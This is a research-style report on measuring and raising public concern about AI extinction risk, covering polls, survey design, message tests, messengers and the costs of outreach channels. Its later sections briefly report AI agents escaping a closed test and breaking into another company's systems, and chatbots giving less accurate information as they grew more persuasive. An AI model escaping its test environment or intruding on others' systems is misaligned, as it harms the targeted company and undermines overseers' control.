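Barten himself calls the method rough. Some participants don't take the questions seriously or contradict themselves, and he doesn't find the 24% very meaningful by itself. He thinks awareness is clearly rising and a sizeable minority is concerned, but it's still unlikely that a majority would support rules aimed specifically at extinction risk.

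Readers of his post also objected that the question doesn't really measure awareness. Someone who has read all of Bostrom but thinks nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids are likelier to cause extinction counts as unaware. Including AI in the top three also reveals little about how likely someone thinks it is to cause extinction. Barten accepts both points but doubts they matter much, because most people find extinction almost absurd and very few seriously worry about three other causes of it.

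The YouGov list suggests otherwise. Respondents who chose at least one cause chose 2.3 on average, so many had enough other worries to push AI off a list of three. A new pandemic could lower the Observatory's figure even if nobody had become less worried about AI. The method can also overstate worry, because a person who can think of only two dangers still has to write a third. Its best defence is that the Observatory also asked participants for probabilities, and the two measures usually moved in the same direction. This agreement makes the method a fair way to follow trends in concern about AI, though it is still a poor way to estimate the true level.

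Even if 24% of Americans do put AI in their top three, most people would still never have connected AI with human extinction. The figure therefore doesn't support one reader's argument that the work of raising awareness is nearly done, but it does raise the question of whether people who believe in the risk care enough to act.

### Salience

*The Argument*'s poll is the most useful here because it asked the same voters about extinction and about their top issues. In the poll, 27% thought extinction because of AI was likely and 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. Only about 2% did both, since 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't list AI. So about 7% of the voters who thought extinction was likely listed AI, hardly more than the roughly 5% among everyone else. Some of that 7% probably listed it because they were worried about their jobs.

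In the hypothetical campaign, 10% of believers ranked the risk high in the better case and 1% in the worse case. The real figure appears to be between the two, and it has far more room to rise than the share of people who believe.

Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a table of answers to an open question, put technology at 1% in September 2026. That figure came too early to show much effect from the month's warnings, but the warnings do not seem to have made AI a leading issue later either. Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities before the midterm elections.

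AI looks more important when a survey lets people rate each issue separately instead of making them choose between issues. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) used separate ratings, and half of the 5,062 adults surveyed were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. But 74% were very concerned about petrol and energy prices, and 73% about the price of food and other goods. Concern can also change quickly when an event affects people's finances. In January, before the war, only 43% had been very concerned about energy prices.

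The time horizon a poll asks about also matters. In a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration (GZERO Media, 2026). People may expect AI to become a big problem without considering it the biggest one today, and politicians facing an election next month will care more about today's problems.

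The Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Its report, *On the Razor's Edge*, describes concern about AI as close to becoming mainstream, because people expect AI to make almost everything they care about worse, from their relationships to their children's chances of finding work. This description comes from the foundation's own press release, which also names five groups it considers ready for civic action. However, people who expect harm often do nothing about it. People were more hopeful about biosecurity and preventing pandemics, where they expected AI to do the most good, according to *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, although many experts fear that AI will help someone start a pandemic.

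Seismic's result does point to a weakness in the usual measures. If a father names unemployment as the country's biggest problem because he thinks AI will take his son's job, his answer isn't counted under technology. AI may therefore matter more to voters than the 1% figure suggests, but mostly through worries about jobs and prices, which are part of everyday life in a way that extinction is not.

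### Running a baseline survey

An organisation should measure all three before it starts, because it can't go back later and find out what people used to think. These questions would do it, in this order:

1. What is the most important problem facing the country? (An empty box.)
2. The Observatory's question about three causes of human extinction, in its original words. (Three empty boxes.)
3. Have you ever heard anyone argue that AI could cause human extinction? If so, where?
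4. How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction in the next 100 years? (From "no chance" to "almost certain", with "don't know".)
5. Rank these six issues by how urgently the government should act on them. (Extinction from AI, job loss from AI and four others, in random order.)
6. How often do you use AI?

The order matters because anyone who has just read a question about AI is likely to write "AI" in the next empty box. For the same reason, the invitation shouldn't mention AI. The third question addresses the critics' complaint by separating people who have never heard the argument from people who have heard it and disagree.

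The number of people needed depends on how small a change the organisation wants to detect. If the share who name AI goes from $p_1$ to $p_2$, each wave needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

people for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% threshold. This assumes a simple random sample. Most pollsters weight their answers instead, so that if too few older men reply, each one who does counts for more. Weighting makes a sample more representative but also makes its results less precise, and pollsters call the loss the *design effect*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) questioned 1,320 adults about AI with a design effect of 1.67. Its margin of error was therefore 3.5 points instead of 2.7, as if it had drawn a simple random sample of only 790.

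| Rise from 24% to | People per wave, simple random sample | People per wave, design effect of 1.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 320 | 530 |
| 29% | 1,220 | 2,030 |
| 27% | 3,310 | 5,520 |
| 26% | 7,350 | 12,270 |

With 300 people per wave, the Observatory can reliably detect a rise of about ten points from the current level, but it will usually miss a rise of five. A small organisation that publishes a few articles is unlikely to move national opinion by even two points, and it would need to survey thousands of people to detect a change that small. Even then, it would need a randomised experiment to show that the articles caused the change.

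If there is money for only one improvement, it should go towards a better sample, for example by adding a few questions to an established national survey that recruits people at random. A larger sample from Prolific would give a more precise estimate of its members' views, but not necessarily the public's. An organisation that has to use Prolific can at least match its participants to the population by age, education and use of AI, and exclude anyone who took part in an earlier wave.

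Researchers should write down which answers count as AI before reading any of them, including whether "the singularity" or "machines taking over" counts. Two people should then sort the answers separately, without knowing which wave each came from, because someone who hopes for a rise will tend to count more of the doubtful answers from the newest wave. The question's wording has to stay the same in every wave. If it must change, a random half of the participants should get the old version and the rest the new one, so that the effect of the wording isn't mistaken for a trend.

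Estimates for small groups within a survey are imprecise. If 60 of 300 participants are under 30 and 24% of them name AI, the margin of error for that group is 11 points, too wide to support a headline about young people. A survey taken in the week of a famous resignation will partly measure reactions to that week's news. A second survey two or three months later would show how much of any rise in mentions of AI had lasted.

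## Choosing the message and the messenger

An organisation learns from a baseline survey how many people have never connected AI with human extinction. It then has to decide what to tell them and who should say it. Researchers have tested articles, videos, single arguments, a public lecture and focus groups, but most tests were small and they measured different things, so some results seem to contradict each other.

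### Whether warnings change what people believe

In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory ran ten surveys of 50 people each, recruiting Americans and Dutch people through Prolific. Each survey featured a different news article or video about the danger. Participants answered the Observatory's usual question about causes of human extinction and estimated the chance that AI would cause it within a century. Then they read or watched the item and answered again. According to the Observatory's *Paper Summary*, the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

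This is a *pre-post design*, in which researchers question the same people before and after they see something. Without a comparison group, researchers can't tell how much of the rise the articles and videos caused. Some participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Others change their answer because being asked twice makes them think again. People who have just watched a video about AI ending humanity will probably write "AI" in the next blank answer box, whether or not the video convinced them.

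The Observatory also reported that awareness rose in 40% of participants, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. The scoring adds another problem. The Observatory counted participants as more aware if they moved AI up the list or named it for the first time. When it scored the percentage estimates in the same way, it counted any rise, however small, as an effect and a fall as no effect.

A survey by another group shows how badly this can mislead. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, 40 people in an early round read an argument that AI is dangerous, with counterarguments listed underneath. Seven then raised their estimate of the risk, 21 lowered it and 12 left it alone. The Observatory's rule would give this text a success rate of

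$$\frac{7}{40} = 17.5\%$$

although it moved three times as many people the other way. The average estimate doesn't have this fault, since falls pull an average down. So the rise from 13.5% to 20.3% is a fair summary of what people wrote, and only the missing comparison group makes it hard to interpret.

The effect is probably real, since Hoes and Gilardi's alarming headlines slightly raised readers' ratings of the danger compared with a control group's.

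Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) offer some further support in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as by saying it "thinks", changes readers' views, and they found little sign that it does. But they also gave 97 people excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. These readers came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether the excerpts changed readers' views about humans losing control of AI.

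That last result is odd, given what the articles were about, possibly because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading to avoid repetition, which makes a change harder to detect. They also changed the questions about safety testing, so part of the drop in confidence could come from the new questions. The finding about society is the most reliable because only that question stayed the same.

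The Harvard event of March 2026 was a much longer exposure, about an hour. Nate Soares summarised the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people whose answers from before and after the event could be matched.

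The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved up the most, by 12 points on average, and none moved down. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down. This suggests that outreach affects newcomers most, though they may also be the most eager to please the speaker, who was in the room and co-wrote the study. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the true rise was smaller.

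The main AI Impacts survey, which left out the counterarguments, found a much smaller change.

| Study | What people saw | Participants | Average before | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022 | An article or video | 500 | 13.5% | 6.8 |
| Harvard event, 2026 | A talk and discussion | 89 | 50.5% | 6.4 |
| AI Impacts, main survey | One written argument | 500 | 24% | 1.3 |

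The most likely explanation is that a television report or an hour with a good speaker gives more opportunity to persuade than a single argument on a survey page. The questions also differed. The Observatory asked only about extinction, the other two also asked about disempowerment, and Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

Even the 1.3 points may be partly noise. In the main survey, 20% of people moved up and 15% moved down. If everyone who moved had picked a direction by coin toss, a gap that large would still turn up about 6% of the time. AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, which claimed to show that AI might threaten humanity but only argued that AI would contribute a lot to music. People found it the third most compelling of the eleven.

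### Which message to use

On 20 and 21 October 2025, the Seismic Foundation tested which messages would make 1,063 Americans most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a politician. The test, described in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, covered 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

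The test used a best-worst method, which market researchers call MaxDiff. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the strongest and the weakest, and did this 15 times. That makes 60 places for 18 messages, so each message came up about 3,500 times across the whole sample. In its simplest form, a message's score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times picked as best} - \text{times picked as worst}}{\text{times shown}}$$

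A message that people picked as best 1,200 times and worst 500 times would score 0.2. The method makes people choose between messages, as a ranking does.

Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children scored nearly as high, and their scores varied least between messages. Existential risk scored lowest overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

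These scores show only how the messages compare with each other. Every screen produces one "best" and one "worst", so the 18 scores average about zero whether all the messages are highly effective or all are useless.

The method also doesn't measure changes in belief. A mother may choose the message about children because she already worries about hers. And people are poor judges of what persuades them. The music argument, for example, came third for being compelling but third from last for raising estimates. So the Seismic result doesn't contradict the rises at Harvard or in the Observatory's surveys. An article can convince someone that extinction is possible, but the prospect of losing their job may still give them more reason to write to a politician.

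Because each theme had only three messages, one bad message could also give a whole theme a low score. That happened to mental health, where one message about an AI therapist lowered the average. The three messages on extinction may not have been the best possible.

The top score for jobs also needs qualifying. People in Seismic's focus groups cared a lot about work but rarely connected it with politics, because many thought it was up to them to retrain. An organisation that exists to inform people about extinction can't simply talk about jobs instead, since someone who signs a petition about redundancies has learned nothing about extinction. Seismic hopes that laws requiring compulsory testing, for example, could be prompted by everyday harms and later cover catastrophic ones too. It concedes that a campaign about everyday harms might achieve nothing more than age limits for chatbots.

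Among arguments about the danger itself, AI Impacts found that the ones that did best described ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people acquiring catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about AI as a rival agent or a second species ranked lower. With roughly 45 people per argument, the exact order means little. Still, campaigners tend to treat disasters that don't involve an AI rebellion as a side issue, and this result is a reason to test arguments about them.

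A harder choice is whether to include objections. In the AI Impacts survey they seemed to turn a small rise into a fall, although that compares separate rounds of the survey, not groups assigned at random. At Harvard, Kestin raised objections and estimates still went up. Soares could answer each one on the spot, whereas the survey participants read the counterarguments without any reply. One reader of the AI Impacts post suggested adding a reply to every counterargument, which would be easy to test. (The Harvard audience had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject, which may explain the difference just as well.)

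Leaving out objections would be a mistake even if it raised the score. Readers will hear them anyway, and an organisation that claims to inform the public shouldn't rely on readers being unaware of the other side.

The objection that most needs an answer may be that other priorities matter more than extinction risk from AI, and another article about how AI could kill everyone doesn't answer it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the 26% of Americans who disagreed with the 2023 statement that called this risk a global priority. This objection was their most common reason, given by 36% of them, and many mentioned climate change.

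There is less reason to write a separate version for every kind of voter. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports on experiments in which highly customised messages and long chatbot conversations worked no better than a single basic argument. The experiments tested political views in general, but they suggest working on one good argument first.

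### Who should deliver it

The Observatory's second study, in April 2023, compared seven media items, with 50 Americans for each. "More aware" means the same as in the 2022 surveys, and the Observatory gave no "more aware" figure for one item.

| Item | More aware | Rise in average estimate, in points | Rise in concern, on a 0–10 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
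| CNBC | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| *Time*, by Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| *Time*, by Barten and Yampolskiy | – | 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | 4 | 0.9 |

More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups. The Existential Risk Observatory concluded that trusted outlets probably have more effect, but said it needed more data.

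The evidence for this is thin. The Fox News video changed people's estimates as much as *The Economist* did, and an article in trusted *Time*, which Barten co-wrote, tied for last. The widest gap in awareness, 52% against 30%, only just exceeds its margin of error of about 19 points, and it is the largest of many possible comparisons. The items also had different authors, arguments and lengths, and longer articles tended to do better. To isolate the outlet's effect, the Observatory would have had to show people the same text under different outlets' names.

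Engagious, a research firm, found a clearer case of a messenger failing when it ran focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script. In July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced their warnings with a plain account of the break-in at Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard of. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), what had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible, and many people were horrified.

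An event could plausibly persuade people who distrust the person warning them. But focus groups are small, Engagious published no figures for the size of the change, and the August script differed in other ways too. For example, it admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, which may have made some listeners less skeptical.

Participants in the July groups also supported all six proposed policies, including government testing and a compulsory off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, a campaign for those policies may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction. Conservatives preferred the specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

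Surveys about trust fit the July result. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) describes a media-measurement firm's survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries. Respondents trusted academics most on AI, and chief executives were among the least trusted. Yet company executives made up 55% of the leading commentators in the news, and academics only 14%. In a poll of Americans aged 18 to 34 covered by TechSpot, at least 65% distrusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI.

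So a professor looks like a better choice than a chief executive, but not everyone trusts professors either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, mainly because they doubt AI scientists' prudence. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind also differs by party. When the Future of Life Institute asked Americans whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, university researchers ranked highest, but one in five respondents, and 29% of conservatives, trusted nobody. A documented event may work better for those people than any spokesperson.

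People can also trust someone without being persuaded by them. In the AI Impacts survey, the appeal to expert opinion was the least persuasive argument, although campaigners use it often. A reader noticed that this was likely because the argument included 5% as an example of an expert estimate of the chance of extinction, while participants' own estimates averaged 24%. Participants who learned that experts were less worried than they were had a good reason to worry less.

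This makes the 2023 survey awkward to quote accurately. Its finding that the typical AI researcher saw a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment will alarm some readers and reassure others, and an organisation that informs the public has to accept both reactions.

### How long the effects last

None of these tests of AI warnings followed up with participants weeks later. The Observatory's summary mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but the Observatory did not check whether the effects it found did.

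The best available comparison comes from elections. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* describes four randomised experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which people talked briefly with a chatbot about a candidate or a ballot measure. About a third of the persuasive effect remained after more than a month.

If the Observatory's 6.8-point rise were entirely real and faded at the same rate, 2.3 points would be left. Nobody has measured how long the effect of warnings about AI lasts. It could fade faster, because an election campaign keeps reminding voters of the candidates, while most people have no reason to think about extinction again the next day. It could also last longer, if every new AI incident reminds people of the argument.

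### A procedure for choosing and testing a message

An organisation should first decide whether it wants to change people's beliefs, priorities or actions, because a different message can work best for each. Polls suggest that priority has the most room to rise. If so, message tests have to include a ranking of issues, and a message that adds five points to people's estimates of the risk without moving AI up that ranking is ineffective.

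A more persuasive message can be less accurate, so every draft should have to meet a standard of accuracy before anyone tests it. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the more persuasive AI models gave less accurate information. The researcher David Rand suspects that a chatbot under pressure to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. This can happen to human writers too. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), which draws on tests of more than 1,000 political videos, includes an example script that opens with AI "projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, without naming a source for the projection. An organisation that only asks which draft works best will sooner or later choose one with an unsourced claim like this.

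A sceptic who didn't write the drafts should therefore check each claim against its source, and check the overall impression too. This draft would pass:

> In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped a closed test and broken into another company's systems. The agents were trying to solve a problem, and OpenAI could still stop them. Some researchers fear that people won't be able to stop more capable systems, and that this could lead to human extinction. Others think this is very unlikely. We want independent experts to test the most powerful systems before release.

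It starts with an event, as the Engagious groups suggest, and ends with a specific request. It also says that OpenAI could still stop the agents, which makes it less frightening but keeps readers from taking the break-in as proof that extinction is coming. Other drafts might begin with jobs, answer the objection that climate change matters more, or quote a professor. (How much fear a message should cause is a separate question.)

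An organisation can cheaply narrow a dozen drafts to three or four with a best-worst test. It should then test those in a randomised experiment with a control group. To compare messengers, it can show the same text under different names, provided that everyone named has agreed to it. An invented endorsement would fail the accuracy check.

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{15.7 \times \sigma^2 \times (1 - r^2)}{d^2}$$

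where $d$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, $\sigma$ is the spread of people's answers, and $r$ is the correlation between their answers before and after. Suppose the estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points and the correlation is 0.8. Detecting a difference of 5 points then takes about 140 people per group. But if only a third of that is left a month later, detecting it takes nine times as many, about 1,270, plus extra for those who don't come back. That is probably why so few researchers measure persistence, and a small organisation may have to share the cost with others.

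The questions should be about what people think now, rather than whether they have changed their minds. In the pilot study in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of participants reported more concern after about three minutes of reading, but people who have just read a warning know which answer is expected. A few factual questions also help to check what readers understood. If an accurate message leaves them thinking that most experts expect extinction, it needs rewriting, even if it scores well. To measure action, it's better to offer a real petition and count the signatures than to ask who would sign one.

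Finally, the organisation should decide before the test how it will score the results, and it should publish decreases in readers' estimates of the risk as well as increases. A reader whose estimate of the chance of extinction drops from 90% to 30% after reading a fair summary of the evidence is probably better informed, but the Observatory's rule would have recorded no effect.

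## Choosing the channel and estimating its cost

To reach people, organisations have tried newspaper articles, debates, open letters, a book, online videos, meetings with lawmakers and a march. They count their results in different units, such as readers, signatures or marchers. There is seldom any record of how many of the people reached changed their minds or did anything afterwards.

### Press articles and debates

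The Existential Risk Observatory started with newspaper opinion pieces, which left enough room to explain the argument with some care. The founders thought that print and an academic co-author made the argument more credible. Writing the pieces themselves also avoided the risk that a journalist would misunderstand an interview. They hired a freelance publicist with journalism experience and sent each piece to editors until one accepted it. They also paid for social media campaigns, partly to see which angle worked best, and reached about 300,000 people.

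For 2022, they aimed for three articles each in leading Dutch and American media. By late 2024, Barten reported four pieces in *TIME* and about 20 other items over two years. He estimated that $35,000 would pay for roughly two more pieces in leading outlets and ten in smaller ones, although he couldn't cleanly separate this work from the rest. A debate with well-known researchers cost about $20,000, including travel, the venue and staff time.

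The articles are cheap because the newspaper already has an audience. A debate with 100 attendees costs $200 per person, which is far too much to spend on changing an ordinary voter's mind but good value if an MP in the audience goes on to propose a law.

### Open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory stopped. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence statement on extinction. It called for no specific action, which is probably why the heads of the leading AI companies were willing to sign it.

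*Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour), a plan by the non-profit ControlAI, says that nobody has since persuaded all the heads of those companies to sign anything as candid. (ASI means artificial superintelligence.) The Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence has over 100,000 signatures, but none from them. Fewer powerful people will sign a letter that asks for more. Wording can also put people off signing. Marleen Stikker, for example, refused to sign the Dutch petition of June 2023 because it used the term "existential risk".

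People have quoted the one-sentence statement for years, but Miotti and colleagues report that most of the lawmakers they meet have never heard of it. They think such statements bring only a brief spike in press coverage unless a campaign follows. They were raising money for such a campaign, so they had an interest in saying this, but their view has some support if most of these lawmakers still don't know the statement after three years.

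A letter to one company about one complaint is easier to judge, because there is something specific to check. In August 2025 the British branch of the protest group PauseAI published a letter from 63 British politicians to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. They accused the company of breaking its safety commitments, because it had not let the government's AI Security Institute test its model Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. *One year of PauseAI UK* notes that Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, a couple of months later. Google may have planned that anyway.

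### Books and films

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and soon reached number seven on the *New York Times* list for print and electronic nonfiction and number eight for hardbacks, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. Its sales then seem to have dropped quickly. In its second week, it was not among the 25 best-selling new hardbacks in the United States listed in Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025), and the 25th sold only 3,694 copies.

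Far more people heard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book than bought it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute did most of the publicity, and it reports that interviews with the two drew millions of views (MIRI, 2025). So the book may have mattered most as a reason for broadcasters to invite them. Reviews were sharply divided. *The Spectator*'s reviewer called the book important, while Adam Becker in *The Atlantic* thought Yudkowsky and Soares were earnest but "just wrong".

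The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. MIRI spent about $7.1 million on all its work in 2025 and had roughly seven people in communications. Several members of Congress told MIRI staff that the book had influenced their thinking, though they may have been being polite. Donors also responded. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that 195 of the 350 donors to its year-end appeal were new. One donor gave the last $2.9 million needed to reach the appeal's $6 million target, and then Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. The book may have paid for itself if it helped persuade either of those two donors, but it may not have influenced them.

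A small organisation can't plan on a bestseller, let alone a film like *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary in which director Daniel Roher investigates the risks of AI while he and his wife expect a baby. According to 4o4-ai's *MIRI Newsletter 125*, the Sundance and SXSW festivals both selected it, and a producer of *Everything Everywhere All at Once* worked on it. Festival selection is little evidence of what viewers did afterwards. To measure that, a researcher could copy Jacobsen's study of *An Inconvenient Truth* and compare, for example, letters to Congress from places near a cinema that showed the film with letters from places further away.

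### Online video and advertising

Online video has the most detailed cost estimates. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, ranked YouTube channels by how much useful viewing they produced per dollar:

$$\text{adjusted minutes} = \text{views} \times \text{length} \times \text{share watched} \times Q_a \times Q_f \times Q_m$$

$Q_a$ is the importance of the audience, where an average human counts as 1. $Q_f$ is how well the video gets an important message across, compared with the videos of Robert Miles, a long-standing AI safety YouTuber. $Q_m$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches the one the donor wants to spread. They then divided the result by the cost, including the value of the creators' unpaid time.

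Miles's channel had about 31.6 million minutes of viewing at an estimated cost of $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar. Giving his audience a weight of 12 raises this to about 380. That weight was based largely on asking some 50 people, most of them at gatherings in San Francisco, which AI safety YouTubers they knew. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos.

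Good channels came out at 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, while paying YouTube to promote an existing video buys about eight unadjusted minutes per dollar. Compared on the same basis, Miles's channel is about four times as cost-effective as advertising, which is still impressive but a much smaller difference than those figures suggest.

The data were also unreliable. Michaël Trazzi, who makes short videos on TikTok, replied that Abramovitch and Chen had underestimated his viewing time tenfold and overstated his costs, and that correcting both raised his score from 18 to 389. Trazzi and the pair disagreed about whether to count his weeks of unpaid work as a cost. The estimates assumed that people watch a third of a podcast, but the average for Trazzi's most popular podcasts was 12%.

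*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* objects that minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. Lucia, a reader of the original estimate, also wanted it to measure some change in the world, not just viewing. They are right, although the three careers credited to Miles are a start. If his videos had produced only those three, each would have cost about $330,000. There are presumably many more, and counting them would be more informative to a donor than adjusting minutes.

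Advertising can reach far more people, but it is expensive. Miotti and colleagues calculate that $16 million would show their adverts between 700 million and 5.3 billion times. Near the low end of that range, each American adult would see an advert about three times, but the calculation assumes that people need to see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it. It would therefore be better to target a tenth of adults, who could each see an advert about 30 times.

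### Briefings of lawmakers

ControlAI wants an international ban on superintelligence and puts much of its effort into meeting lawmakers. It began in Britain at the end of 2024 with no contacts. Its staff wrote to lawmakers, explained the risk of extinction to those who agreed to meet, and asked each of them to sign a public statement. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, one of its advisers, describes the first six months. By May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 of them in Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

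The statement is much milder than ControlAI's goal. It notes that prominent people have called extinction risk a global priority, warns that superintelligent AI would compromise security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Lawmakers can sign it even if they don't think extinction is likely or want a ban. According to *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (2026), ControlAI turned to the case for prohibition later, as lawmakers learned more about the subject.

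*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) compares this record with eight other British campaigns and finds it among the fastest and most efficient. Its two authors disclose that they belong to a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff helped to found. Their own figures support a more modest verdict if one divides the number of Westminster signatories by the staff time spent on parliamentary work.

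| Campaign | Westminster signatories | Duration | Parliamentary staff | Signatories per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 93 | 16 months | about 3 | 23 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate) | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |

ControlAI won about as many signatories per staff-year as the better campaigns in this comparison. That is a good result for a subject most lawmakers had never considered, and its staff won another 32 signatures outside Westminster in the same time. But the Big Ask, which won the fewest per staff-year, is the one that got a new kind of law passed, the Climate Change Act of 2008.

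About half of the lawmakers who met ControlAI without already supporting it later signed. Lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email, so the rate may fall as the campaign reaches the rest. Emails from the public achieved much less, with lgonza crediting more than 10,000 of them with five to ten signatures.

The campaign has led to two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026 a group of MPs also proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, but the Commons had not considered it by early May. Ministers decide most of what becomes law, and lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters in just over a year, compared with about one with ControlAI.

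The model seems to work for very small teams. In Canada, one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and the Canadian Parliament then held several hearings on the risks. Miotti and colleagues want to do this on a far larger scale, and put their chance of winning an international ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and 30% with $500 million. They admit that these odds are mostly gut feeling. A reader quoted in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* asked why the second figure should be 30% rather than 3% or 0.003%, and the British and Canadian results give no basis for choosing among them.

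### Protest

On 28 February 2026, protesters marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300 protesters and called it the largest protest yet to focus on AI. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a participant described marching with "thousands" of others. Because attendance figures can differ this much, anyone paying for a protest should check their source.

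Not everyone at the march was worried about extinction. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, and *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that the two groups were present in equal numbers. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes speakers on quite different subjects. The march is a good example of cooperation between the two camps, but perhaps only 150 people came because of the risks of future AI.

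PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year, which also paid for the letter to Hassabis and helped to bring about a debate in Parliament. *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Independent* covered the march. A year earlier, the group's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people, and it reports that attendance has doubled about every seven months. It hopes one day to bring a million people to Westminster. At that rate, growing from 300 to a million would take

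$$7 \times \log_2\left(\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{300}\right) \approx 82 \text{ months}$$

or until the end of 2032, and few movements keep doubling for that long. PauseAI UK expects an AI disaster to speed things up, which is plausible but not something it can put in a budget.

### What one changed mind costs

An organisation can estimate the price of changing one person's view for good:

$$\text{cost per lasting change} = \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{audience} \times \text{share who read} \times \text{share who change} \times \text{share who still hold the view later}}$$

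Suppose it spends $35,000 on a dozen articles in outlets with a combined two million readers. If 5% of those readers see one of the articles, 10% of them change their view and 35% of those still hold the new view months later, the articles will have lastingly changed the views of 3,500 people, at $10 each. Apart from the $35,000, these figures are illustrative guesses. The table shows the effect of changing one guess at a time.

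| Guess | Low value | Cost per person | High value | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | 1 million | $20 | 3 million | $7 |
| Share who read | 1% | $50 | 10% | $5 |
| Share who change | 1% | $100 | 40% | $2.50 |
| Share who still hold the view | 10% | $35 | 50% | $7 |

Doubling any of the four inputs halves the cost, so the most important one to pin down is the least known, the share of readers who change their minds. Barten told donors that 34% to 50% of readers newly connected AI with extinction. The AI Impacts survey, which also counted people who moved the other way, found a net gain of only five percentage points. The formula gives $2.50 per person who changes their mind if the share is 40%, and $20 if it is 5%. With every guess at its low value, ten people change their minds, at $3,500 each.

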